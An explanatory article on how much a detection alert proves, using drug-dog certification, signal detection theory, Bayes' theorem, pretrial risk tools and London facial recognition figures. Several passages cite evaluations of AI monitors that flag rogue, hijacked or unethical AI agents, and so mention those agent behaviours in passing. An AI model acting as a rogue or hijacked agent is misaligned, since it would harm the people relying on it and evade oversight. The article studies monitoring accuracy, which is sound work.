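# How much a detection alert proves: drug dogs, base rates and AI screening

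## What an alert is and the ways it can be wrong

An alert is a detector's signal that a particular thing, the target, may be present. Police and customs services use dogs to find drugs and explosives by smell. Companies and public bodies now use AI systems to screen chatbot conversations for misuse, bag scans for weapons, camera footage for the faces of wanted people, and the text an AI agent reads for hidden instructions that would hijack it. In most of these settings, the great majority of cases are innocent, and someone has to decide what to do about each alert.

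A drug dog can pass its certification test and still be wrong in most of the searches it prompts. SWGDOG's *General Guidelines* (2006), written by a US scientific working group on detection dogs, sets one pass mark. A dog and handler must find at least 90% of the targets and, where the test consists of separate objects, may alert on at most 10% of the objects that hold no target. The guidelines give the example of a test with 24 pieces of luggage, four of which hold a target. One false alert among the other 20 is a false-alert rate of 5%. If the dog also finds all four targets, four of its five alerts are right.

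If the same dog works at a railway station where one traveller in a hundred carries drugs, it meets 99 people without drugs for every carrier. With a false alert rate of 5%, it alerts on about five of those 99, so most of its alerts are wrong even though it performs exactly as it did in the test. The test measured the share of clean objects that the dog alerts on, but a traveller who objects to being searched for nothing is concerned with the share of alerts that are false.

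### How a dog team gives an alert

Trainers teach a detection dog to perform one fixed behaviour, called the final response, at the source of an odour. It may be passive, such as sitting or staring, or active, such as barking or scratching. *Canine Olfactory Thresholds to Amyl Acetate in a Biomedical Detection Scenario* (Concha, Guest and colleagues, 2019) describes the training of ten dogs at a British charity, Medical Detection Dogs. The dogs searched for a solvent called amyl acetate on a carousel with eight arms, each holding a small pot.

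The trainers first paired a clicker's sound with food, so that a click could mark a correct choice. The dogs then looked for a piece of tennis ball, which was easy to smell, and earned a click and food for sniffing longer at the arm that held it. After a few sessions, the handler told the dog to sit at the correct arm and rewarded the sit. The trainers then replaced the tennis ball with amyl acetate in mineral oil, and later filled the other seven pots with plain mineral oil, so the dogs had to tell the odour from its carrier. A dog earned nothing for sitting at the wrong pot. On blank runs, when no pot held the target, it earned food by coming back to the handler without sitting.

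Blank runs, in which no position holds a target, help keep dogs from learning to expect one in every line. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* (Lazarowski, Krichbaum and colleagues, 2020) notes that dogs tend to alert falsely at the last position in a line. If every line in training holds one target, a dog that has passed over all the other positions has good reason to expect the target in the last, regardless of what it smells there.

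Outside the laboratory, any accuracy figure for a detection dog measures the dog and its handler together, because the handler has to recognise and report the alert. The OSAC Lexicon's *Alert* entry (OSAC develops US forensic standards) defines an alert as a characteristic change in the dog's behaviour "as recognized by the canine handler". Under IPCA's *Standards Narcotic Certification* (2018), a find counts only if the handler says the word "alert" to the official. Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025), who tested 56 explosives-dog teams in *Explosive detection canines in the field*, point out that either partner can therefore cause an error. The dog may miss the explosive or respond to something else, or the handler may misread a correct response. DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) warn in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* that handlers can also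 call an alert the dog has not shown, or prompt one without meaning to.

According to SWGDOG's *Terminology* (2006), agencies have also differed in what they call an alert, from a dog's first change of behaviour to its full final response. An agency that records every change of behaviour will have more alerts on file, both right and wrong, than one that records only the final response, such as sitting.

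### How a classifier gives a flag

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. Its developers train it on labelled examples until it tends to compute higher scores for examples with the target than for examples without it. It then scores each new case, and the software flags every case whose score reaches a threshold chosen by the operator. A misuse screen would flag a conversation that scores 0.83 if the threshold were 0.8, but not if it were 0.9. The score is not necessarily a probability, even though it often runs from 0 to 1.

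A dog team normally records only a yes or a no, but an AI screening system can also keep its score on file. An operator can then go back over last month's cases and count how many flags a stricter threshold would have raised.

Counting the errors of a drug dog or an AI screen requires first deciding what its target is. OSAC's *Standard for the Systematic Verification of Alternative Training Aids* (2026) defines the target as "the odor for which the canine is trained to respond", but the officer who opens the bag wants the drug. If the bag held cannabis yesterday and still smells of it, the dog's alert is correct by the trainer's definition but a false alarm to the officer. SWGDOG classes such cases as an "unconfirmed alert" and concedes that in the field nobody can tell lingering odour from a mistake. The two definitions can also disagree about misses. SWGDOG's *Substance Detector Dogs* (2007)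 lists marijuana, cocaine, heroin and methamphetamine as the basic training odours, with others added as the mission requires. If a dog trained only on those four walks past a bag of ecstasy, the police would call it a miss, even though the dog was never trained to find ecstasy. AI screens have the same problem. A classifier whose training labels mark any text on making explosives will flag a chemistry teacher, which is correct by those labels but a false alarm for an operator who wants to find people planning an attack.

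### The four outcomes

Once the target is defined, every screened case falls into one of four cells. The table below assumes that a drug dog screens 10,000 travellers, 1% of whom carry drugs, and alerts on 90% of carriers and 5% of everyone else. These rates are generous for a working dog, since none of the 56 teams that Karpinsky and colleagues tested would have passed the certification standard under study.

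| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Carrying drugs** | 90 hits (true positives) | 10 misses (false negatives) | 100 |
| **Not carrying drugs** | 495 false alarms (false positives) | 9,405 correct rejections (true negatives) | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

All the usual measures are fractions made from these cells.

| Measure | Fraction | Value here | Other names |
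|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | carriers ÷ people screened | 100 ÷ 10,000 = 1% | prevalence |
| Sensitivity | hits ÷ carriers | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% | recall, true-positive rate |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms ÷ non-carriers | 495 ÷ 9,900 = 5% | false-positive rate, 1 − specificity |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | hits ÷ alerts | 90 ÷ 585 = 15.4% | precision |
| Find rate | searches that find drugs ÷ searches after an alert | 15.4% at best | success rate |
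| Flag rate | alerts ÷ people screened | 585 ÷ 10,000 = 5.85% | alert rate |

Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate each use only one row of the first table. Sensitivity is the share of carriers who trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-carriers who do, so neither changes if more carriers walk past. The PPV uses the "Alert" column, which includes people from both rows, so it depends on how many people are in each row.

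The find rate equals the PPV only if officers search everyone who draws an alert and miss nothing. If they fail to find the drugs on nine of the 90 carriers, the find rate drops to 81 in 585, or 13.8%, even though the dog's accuracy hasn't changed. Published search figures for drug dogs, such as those from New South Wales in Australia, are find rates. The flag rate is the only measure in the list that an operator can calculate without knowing who is a target. When targets are rare, it is close to the false-alarm rate because nearly everyone screened is clean.

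People also quote plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. Here it is 9,495 in 10,000, or about 95%, which is lower than the 99% a dog would score if it never alerted.

### Names with more than one meaning

"Hit rate" is the most misleading of the names because it has two meanings. In signal detection theory, and in research on dogs such as the review by Lazarowski and colleagues, it means hits divided by the number of targets presented, which is sensitivity. In police statistics it usually means the share of searches that found something. The police usage makes sense because SWGDOG gives "hit" as another word for a confirmed alert, so dividing hits by searches gives a find rate. The dog in the table has a hit rate of 90% in the first sense and about 15% in the second.

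"False-positive rate" can mean at least three fractions. The 495 false alarms are 5% of the 9,900 people without drugs, 84.6% of the 585 alerts, and 4.95% of all 10,000 people screened. Statisticians call the second figure the false discovery rate. The first and third are so close that a reader may not notice a switch between them, but they would differ clearly if drugs were common among the people screened.

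Studies can also count false alerts in different units. Karpinsky and colleagues divided false alerts by the number of blank and distractor items they set out. DeChant and colleagues reported the share of teams that called a false alert anywhere in a search area. In a room with no target, 40% of the professional teams did so. A room offers a dog many places to be wrong, so a 40% rate per room isn't necessarily worse than a 5% rate per item. If a dog had a 1% chance of a false alert at each of 50 places, independently, it would give at least one in about 40% of rooms with no target. An AI screen's error rate per conversation can likewise be much higher than its error rate per message.

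An open search may have no proper denominator for a false-alert rate. Lazarowski and colleagues point out that a room contains an unlimited number of possible odour sources, so nobody can count how many the dog correctly ignored. They suggest reporting the PPV instead. SWGDOG's guidelines deal with the problem by allowing at most one false alert per search area. That limit is a count, so it cannot be compared with a percentage from a line of suitcases.

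### Ability and willingness to say yes

Two dogs may differ in how often they alert because one has a better nose, or because one alerts on weaker evidence. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It grew out of work on radar, where an operator must pick out an echo from the noise always on the screen. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) described the general problem of an observer who receives a varying voltage and must decide whether its source is noise alone or a signal plus noise. Their mathematics came from the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where Spike Tanner applied it to psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli (Acoustics Today, 2021).

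In the nineteenth century, the psychophysicist Gustav Fechner had treated a sensation as a noisy measurement, so that the same weight feels slightly heavier on one lift than on the next. The theory extends this idea to any yes-or-no detection. Each case produces some amount of evidence, a single number. These amounts are scattered around a low average for cases without the target and a higher average for cases with it. In the standard version, both scatters are bell curves of equal width. Where the curves overlap, the same amount of evidence can come from either kind of case, so no rule can avoid every error. The detector alerts whenever the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the target that pass the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of cases without the target that pass it.

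Two numbers then describe the detector. The first, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. It expresses ability. The second, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves, and it expresses willingness to say yes. A positive c means a cautious detector and a negative c a ready one. Both follow from the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate:

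d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(sensitivity) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve with that proportion of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the average. So z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For the dog in the table, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.05) is −1.64. This gives d′ = 1.28 + 1.64, or 2.93 using unrounded values, and c = −½ (1.28 − 1.64), or 0.18. The dog separates the two kinds of traveller well and leans slightly towards not alerting. Conventions for c vary. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, measures the criterion from the average of the noise curve, which would put the same threshold at 1.64.

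The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows why the separation is useful with an example of two people in a memory test, who must say which faces they have seen before. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% and wrongly claims to know 50%. Both have a d′ of about 2, which means they tell old faces from new ones about equally well. Averaged over old and new faces, the first is right 84% of the time and the second only 74%, because the second says "old" on much weaker evidence, with a c of about −1.

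Dogs, too, seem to work from graded evidence. Concha, Mills and colleagues (2014), in *Using Sniffing Behavior to Differentiate True Negative from False Negative Responses*, analysed 200 videos of ten dogs at a carousel frame by frame. The first sniff lasted on average 0.27 seconds at clean samples that the dogs correctly passed over, 0.41 seconds at targets they missed and 0.50 seconds at targets they alerted to. The dogs often sniffed missed targets a second time, which they never did with the clean samples they passed over. The times at missed targets varied widely and the sample of dogs was small, but the results are consistent with some misses coming from dogs that smelled something and fell short of their threshold for sitting. *Dog Owners’ Survey reveals Medical Alert Dogs can alert to multiple conditions* uses the same idea to distinguish conservative dogs, which alert only when the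 odour closely matches their training, from liberal ones, which accept a looser match. In a working team, the handler adds a second threshold by deciding whether the dog's behaviour counts as an alert.

The formulas can fail on short tests. A dog that finds every target and never alerts falsely has a sensitivity of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0, and z is infinite for both. A common correction replaces a false-alarm rate of 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials without a target, and makes the matching change to a sensitivity of 1. *A dual role of prestimulus spontaneous neural activity in visual object recognition* applies this correction to human observers. With it, a flawless result on the 24 pieces of luggage becomes a sensitivity of 0.875 and a false-alarm rate of 0.025, which gives a d′ of 3.1, only slightly above the 2.93 of the dog that makes mistakes.

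### The ROC curve and the missing base rate

Loosening the threshold raises both the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, plots one against the other for every possible threshold. For a detector with a d′ of 2.93 and bell curves of equal width, the sensitivity is 43% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 73% at 1%, 90% at 5% and 95% at 10%. The detector's ability is the same at all four points. A tester can draw the whole curve from a classifier's stored scores, but an ordinary certification test of a dog gives only one point on it.

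The area under the curve, or AUROC, summarizes it in one number, the chance that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the target than to a randomly chosen case without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, the dog in the table would have an AUROC of 0.98.

The ROC curve and the area under it (AUROC) do not depend on the base rate. One axis of the curve uses only cases with the target and the other only cases without it, so the relative size of the two groups does not affect the curve. The AUROC compares pairs made up of one case from each group, however rare either group is. Both measures are therefore useful for comparing detectors on the same kinds of case, but they cannot show by themselves how often an alert is right. Calculating that requires the base rate and Bayes' theorem.

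The table shows the effect of screening more people who aren't carriers. Suppose the dog screens the same 100 carriers among 99,900 other people instead of 9,900. If the added people are no harder to tell from carriers than the first group, the sensitivity is still 90%, the false-alarm rate 5% and the AUROC 0.98. But false alarms rise from 495 to 4,995, and the share of alerts that are right falls from 15.4% to 1.8%.

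## Working out the chance that an alert is right

The share of alerts that are right depends on the detector's sensitivity, its false-alarm rate and the base rate. Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability, combines the three. The easiest way to apply it is to imagine a set number of people and count the right and wrong alerts.

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, like the drug dog above, and screens 10,000 people, 2% of whom carry the target. It alerts on 180 of the 200 carriers and on 490 of the other 9,800 people. Of its 670 alerts, 180 are right, so the PPV is 27%. The table repeats the count at other base rates. All four rates are illustrative, not estimates for a real station or website.

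| Base rate | Hits | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 of 5,000 | 250 of 5,000 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 67% |
| 2% | 180 of 200 | 490 of 9,800 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 9 of 10 | about 500 of 9,990 | 1.8% |

As a formula, the count becomes:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

### The odds form

The same calculation is shorter in odds, which compare the number of cases with the target to the number without it. A base rate of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Among the people who draw an alert, the odds are hits to false alarms. Hits are the sensitivity times the number of carriers, and false alarms are the false-alarm rate times the number of non-carriers. Dividing one by the other gives:

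odds after the alert = odds before the alert × (sensitivity ÷ false-alarm rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. For this detector it is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18, so an alert multiplies the odds by 18 whatever they were before. Odds of 1 to 49 become 18 to 49. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two, which here is 18 ÷ 67, or 27%, as in the table. For the other three base rates, the odds after an alert are 18 to 1, 18 to 9 and 18 to 999.

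For very rare targets, multiplying the base rate by the likelihood ratio gives a good estimate of the chance that an alert is right. At a base rate of 0.1%, this gives 1.8%, which is correct. At 2%, it gives 36%, but the correct answer is 27%, so the shortcut is safe only when the result is no more than a few per cent.

The rule also covers people who draw no alert. A carrier has a 10% chance of drawing no alert, and anyone else has a 95% chance, so the absence of an alert multiplies the odds that a person is carrying the target by 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.105. At a base rate of 10%, this cuts the chance that the person is a carrier to 1.2%. At a base rate of 0.1%, it raises the chance that the person is not carrying the target only from 99.9% to 99.99%.

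### The base-rate fallacy

People often leave out the base rate and treat a detector's sensitivity as the chance that its alert is right. Psychologists call this the base-rate fallacy. An early discussion is *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, by Meehl and Rosen (1955). According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen had seen their colleagues make this mistake with diagnostic signs. If 90% of patients with a disorder show a certain sign, that does not mean 90% of people with the sign have the disorder.

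The best-known experiment is in Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They gave two groups the same short personality sketches, which they said were picked at random from 100 descriptions of engineers and lawyers. They told one group that 30 of the 100 described engineers, and the other that 70 did. On average, the first group put the chance that a sketch described an engineer at 50%, and the second put it at 55%.

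Both groups read the same sketches, so the likelihood ratios were the same and only the odds beforehand differed, by a factor of 5.4. By the odds form, if the first group was right to answer 50% for a sketch, the second should have answered about 84%. One sketch, of a man called Dick, gave no clue to his job, yet the typical answer in both groups was still 50%. With no sketch, people correctly answered 30% and 70%.

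A later paper, *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980), reports that people combine the base rate with other information when both seem equally relevant to the case, but ignore the base rate when it seems less relevant. An alert on a particular bag is likely to seem more relevant than a figure about all bags.

The chance that an alert is right is easier to work out by counting people than by multiplying percentages. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* gives the example of a mammogram with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 9%, in a group where 1% of women have breast cancer. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of them test positive, but so do about 89 of the other 990. Only 9 of about 98 positive results are right, or about 9%. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a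 meta-analysis in which 4% of participants solved such problems when the numbers were given as probabilities and 24% when they were given as counts. Weber and colleagues found that many of those who still failed with counts had turned them back into probabilities before calculating.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the same reasoning to programs that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson argued that the false-alarm rate is what limits such a program, contrary to earlier belief. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), uses the example of a small office network that produces a million log records a day. Axelsson grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each and assumed two intrusions a day, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

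If the program catches every intrusion and gives a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are right. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% are right. But if the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, the program produces about 100 false alarms a day, or 50 for every intrusion, and only 2% of its alarms are right even if it misses nothing. Axelsson recommended comparing false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect. Several of the systems whose published results he reviewed had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than his target, although the best came close to it.

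### How strong an alert has to be

An operator may know what share of alerts must be right and want to know how good a detector that would take. Call the required share α and the base rate π. The odds after an alert must then be at least α/(1 − α). Those odds equal the likelihood ratio times π/(1 − π), so dividing both sides by π/(1 − π) gives the minimum:

likelihood ratio ≥ [α/(1 − α)] × [(1 − π)/π]

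Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, proves this bound from Bayes' theorem and applies it to tools that US courts use before trial to assess whether a defendant would commit a violent offence if released. The table gives the required ratios from the paper and adds a last column calculated with the same formula.

| Share of alerts that must be right | Base rate 10% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 3% | Base rate 2% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.01% |
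|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.0 | 6.3 | 10.8 | 16.3 | 33 | 3,333 |
| 50% | 9.0 | 19 | 32.3 | 49 | 99 | 9,999 |
| 75% | 27 | 57 | 97 | 147 | 297 | 29,997 |
| 90% | 81 | 171 | 291 | 441 | 891 | 89,991 |

The detector in the running example has a ratio of 18, so its alerts are right at least half the time only if at least one case in 19 contains the target.

In most US jurisdictions, police arrest between 2% and 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before trial. At 3%, a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time, and Pollanen puts current tools at about 2 to 6. He calculates the ratio directly for one of them, COMPAS, from public records of 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS gave this label to 39.6% of those later arrested for violence and 9.2% of the others, a ratio of 4.3. The records used a broader definition of violence,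 so the base rate was higher, at 17.3%, and 47% of the labels were right. At a base rate of 3%, the same ratio would make 12% of them right.

The evidence for other tools is less direct. Pollanen infers low ratios from their AUROCs, which have a median of 0.68 in a review of 19 instruments, but an AUROC does not determine the ratio at any particular threshold. A critic could also object that the base rates come only from defendants whom judges released, and that those kept in jail may be more dangerous. Pollanen replies that even doubling the base rate to 6% would lower the required ratio to about 16, which is still well above his range for current tools. The objection would succeed only if the base rate were wrong by much more than that.

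Developers often respond to disappointing results by recalibrating, which means rescaling a detector's scores so that, for example, about 30% of the cases with a score of 0.3 contain the target. Pollanen proves that this cannot improve the likelihood ratio. Rescaling keeps the cases in the same order, so if a score of 0.8 becomes 0.3, flagging every case above 0.3 on the new scale selects the same cases as flagging every case above 0.8 on the old one. The sensitivity and the false-alarm rate stay the same, and so does the likelihood ratio, which is the first divided by the second. Recalibration can still make the scores easier to read as probabilities.

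A stricter threshold can raise the ratio. If the bell curves described earlier hold for the drug dog, its ratio rises from 18 at a false-alarm rate of 5% to 73 at 1% and about 430 at 0.1%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the strictest setting would raise the PPV from 1.8% to about 30%, but the dog would find only 43% of the targets. The calculation also assumes the curves are accurate far out in their tails, where testers have few cases to check them against. Pollanen concludes that for the Public Safety Assessment, the most widely adopted of the newer court tools, a threshold strict enough to make half the labels right at a 3% base rate would miss most of the people it was meant to find.

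An AI system that screens requests for misuse has to meet a much stricter requirement if one request in 10,000 is bad. A million requests would then include 100 bad ones, and a screen with 90% sensitivity would flag 90 of them. For at least half of its flags to be right, it could raise no more than 90 false alarms among the other 999,900 requests, a false-alarm rate of about 0.009%. A screen with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 50,000. Catching all 100 bad requests would help very little, because the limit would rise only to 100 false alarms.

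### Likelihood ratios of some AI detectors

Several recent evaluations of AI detectors give enough figures to calculate a likelihood ratio. *StepShield* (2026) tests monitors for rogue AI agents, including a language model that judges the agent's actions and a simpler program that looks for fixed patterns. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests language models that check a paper's references. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers detectors of attacks that take over an agent. The medical article *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* calculates the PPV of an AI system that screens 50-year-olds for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder.

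| Detector | Source | Likelihood ratio | PPV at the source's base rate | PPV if the base rate were 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judging agents | *StepShield* | 17 | 60% at 8.1% | 15% |
| Pattern matcher for agents | *StepShield* | 1.1 | 8.9% at 8.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash checking references | *HALLMARK* | 5.0 | 9.3% at 2% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.1 checking references | *HALLMARK* | 2.0 | 4.0% at 2% | 2.0% |
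| One hijacking detector | *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* | 4.0 | 7.6% at 2% | 3.9% |
| AI reading of heart traces | *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* | 3.9 | 1.9% at 0.5% | 3.7% |

The ratios in the last column make all six comparable. The language model in *StepShield* is the strongest of them, with almost the same ratio as the drug dog, but the high share of rogue cases in its test set, 8.1%, also contributed a good deal to its PPV of 60%. The pattern matcher catches 86% of rogue agents but also flags 78% of the harmless ones, so its alert raises the chance that an agent is rogue only from 8.1% to 8.9%.

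*HALLMARK* contains a similar case. Two DeepSeek models detect at least 89% of the bad references, yet fewer than 3% of their alerts are right at a 2% base rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash detects fewer bad references than GPT-5.1 but has more than twice its PPV, because it raises far fewer false alarms. A different base rate would change both PPVs, but Gemini's would still be higher because its likelihood ratio is higher. Newer models may well have higher ratios, but the ratio needed to reach a given PPV at a given base rate will be the same.

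### Rare targets and reliable alerts

Most alerts can be right even when the target is rare. This happens when hits outnumber false alarms, which for a rare target means that the false-alarm rate is lower than the base rate times the sensitivity. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), a report on AI evaluators that check an educational AI product, warns that even a 1% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than hits once real failures become rare. Whether it does depends on how rare the failures are. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, 8% of alerts are right if one answer in 1,000 is a failure, but 83% are right if one in 20 is.

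DNA matching shows that an alert can be strong evidence even when the target is extremely rare. Suppose a database holds a million people, one of whom left the sample, and an unrelated person has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching it. The base rate is only one in a million, but a search would produce on average 0.001 false matches, so a match would almost certainly be right. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) explains that real DNA matches are strong evidence because chance matches are so rare that enlarging the database hardly matters. Live facial recognition can also have a high PPV even though wanted people are rare in a crowd.

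Pollanen contrasts DNA with a surveillance system that checks 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited or payments made. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching a suspicious pattern on any one attribute. The chance of matching on 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But if the system flags anyone who matches on any 15 of the 1,000, the chance rises to 0.0226%, or about 226 false alerts in a city of a million. If the city had ten real targets and the system flagged them all, about 4% of its alerts would be right. A vendor who quoted the first probability for the second kind of system would make it look almost infallible.

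Some AI detectors also produce few false alarms. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* compares several at a 2% attack rate and finds one, based on word frequencies, whose alerts are still right more than half the time. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can predict from an AI agent's early steps if it will do something unethical. The benchmark's paper illustrates the fallacy with a detector that has 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate. At a base rate of 8%, only 44% of that detector's alerts are right. In the test itself, every alert from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right, but the model missed 31% of the unethical cases.

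GPT-5.4 could still give false alarms despite that result. The benchmark has at most 1,000 pairs of cases, and seeing no false alarms in 1,000 harmless cases is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, with the same sensitivity, 95% of alerts would be right if the base rate were 8%, but only about 19% if it were 0.1%.

### Conditions for using the formula

The minimum likelihood ratio holds for any detector, because it follows from the definitions of the rates. Pollanen notes that it applies to a simple statistical model, a neural network and human judgement, and it also applies to a dog and its handler. At a 1% base rate, a detector with a ratio below 99 cannot reach a PPV of 50%, however well it is trained or however much computing power it uses. But the calculation is only correct for a real screen if the operator has defined the target, knows the base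 rate and uses error rates that fit the people or messages being screened.

The definition of the target affects both the base rate and the false-alarm rate. Suppose that 2% of travellers carry drugs and another 3% carry only the smell of drugs they no longer have, and that a dog alerts on 90% of both groups and 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 travellers, it alerts on 180 people with drugs, 270 with only the smell and 475 with neither. So 49% of the alerts are right if the target is the odour, but only 19% if it is the drug. Combining the base rate from one definition with the false-alarm rate from the other would give a figure that is wrong for both.

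Base rates are often little more than guesses. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day because he had no good figures. *PreAct-Bench* takes its 8% from the share of chatbot requests that are malicious, and describes this as only a stand-in for how often AI agents misbehave. *HALLMARK* uses a 2% base rate in its main example, which may be too high. It cites a count in which 53 of 4,841 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, contained bad references. That is about 1.1% of papers, but a checker examines individual references, and a much smaller share of those are bad. Such errors matter most when targets are rare, because the PPV is then almost proportional to the base rate. If the true base rate is half the assumed one, about half as many alerts will be right.

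The false-alarm rate depends on which harmless cases the detector screens. The hijacking detector in the table above flags 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of the harmless runs that most resemble attacks. An operator whose agents often do work that looks like an attack should therefore expect a lower PPV than one whose agents do routine work, even if both use the same detector and face the same number of attacks.

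## Reading a published accuracy figure

Operators of detectors usually publish a single percentage instead of the sensitivity, the false-alarm rate and the base rate together. The reader has to work out which two counts they divided to get that percentage. The same ten mistakes can appear as 0.0003% or as 0.5%, depending on the number they are divided by.

### Live facial recognition in London

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with photographs on a watchlist of people the police want to find or check on. The software scores how closely each face resembles each photograph and alerts an officer when a score reaches a set threshold. The officer then looks at the camera image and the matching photograph and decides whether to stop the person.

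London's main police force, the Met, scanned about 3.1 million faces between September 2024 and September 2025. The system raised 2,077 alerts, and 10 of them were false. The press statement, the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), puts the false alert rate at 0.0003%. Two calculations are possible:

10 false alerts ÷ 3,100,000 faces = 0.0003%

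10 false alerts ÷ 2,077 alerts = 0.48%

The first result is very close to the false-alarm rate, because almost nobody who passes the camera is on the watchlist. Passers-by can use it to judge how likely the system is to pick them out by mistake. The second result is the share of alerts that were wrong, which matters more to an officer about to stop someone. It implies a PPV (the share of alerts that were right) of about 99.5%.

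Both figures are good even though listed people are so rare, and the odds form shows how this is possible. About one face in 1,500 produced a correct alert (2,067 in all) and one in 310,000 produced a false alert, so an alert was about 207 times as likely to be right as wrong. If the cameras recognise 90% of the listed people who pass, the likelihood ratio is about 280,000, compared with 18 for the drug dog.

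The Met's choice of denominator follows official guidance. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police in England and Wales, defines the false alert rate as false alerts divided by everyone who passes through the camera's view. It expects the rate to be 0.1% or less in most settings, but a force can meet that guideline even when most of its alerts are wrong. At a rate of 0.1%, the Met's 3.1 million faces would have produced 3,100 false alerts. If the number of correct alerts had stayed at 2,067, 60% of all alerts would have been wrong.

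The wording of a claim can hide its denominator. In its answers to frequently asked questions, British Transport Police, the force for the railways, cites the Met's experience that about "1 in 230,000 recognitions" is incorrect. This can only mean one false alert for every 230,000 faces, because the Met raised only 2,077 alerts in a whole year. Most readers, however, would take a recognition to be an alert.

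Newer counts are similar. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment up to 16 October, and its rows total about 4.65 million faces, 2,880 alerts and 17 confirmed false alerts. The confirmed false alerts amount to 0.0004% of faces and 0.59% of alerts. About 50 other alerts are listed as true but "unconfirmed", which suggests that officers judged the match was right without establishing who the person was. Even if all of those were wrong, the PPV would be about 97.7%.

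The record also gives a false alert rate for each deployment, again per face, so the rate looks tiny even when a large share of the alerts are false. At Cricklewood Broadway on 3 August, one alert in six was false, but the rate in the record is 0.028% because it is calculated over 3,500 faces. In Uxbridge on 1 October, there was one false alert among 12,308 faces. That is 0.008%, but the printed figure is 0.00008%, probably because somebody added a percentage sign to the fraction without multiplying it by 100. Readers can catch such mistakes only when a force publishes the counts as well as the percentage.

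A high PPV is not a fixed property of the technology. According to South West Londoner, 87.5% of the Met's alerts were false in 2020, compared with 0.56% in 2025.

### The same rate per face and opposite results

Two recent trials in London had almost the same false-alert rate per face, but nearly every alert was right in the first and none was right in the second. In Croydon, the Metropolitan Police mounted cameras on lampposts and other street furniture between October 2025 and March 2026, and published the results in *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. British Transport Police began a trial at railway stations on 11 February 2026. The table uses the figures for the rail trial up to June, from Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

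| | Croydon, the Met | Railway stations, British Transport Police |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | over 470,000 | over 330,000 |
| False alerts | 1 | 1 |
| False alerts per face | about 0.0002% | about 0.0003% |
| Correct alerts | at least 173, if each arrest followed one | 0 |
| PPV | at least 99.4% | 0% |

Statewatch's *England* (2026) points out that the Met has not released its full evaluation of the Croydon pilot. However, the Met's deployment record covers the second half of the period. It lists 12 deployments in North End, Croydon, from January to March, with about 262,000 faces and 161 alerts, one of which was false. These are also the Met's own counts, but they agree with the press statement and give the same PPV of 99.4%.

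The rail trial has continued with the same result. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that by the end of September the trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces, cost £320,000, and produced one false match and no arrests directly from the system.

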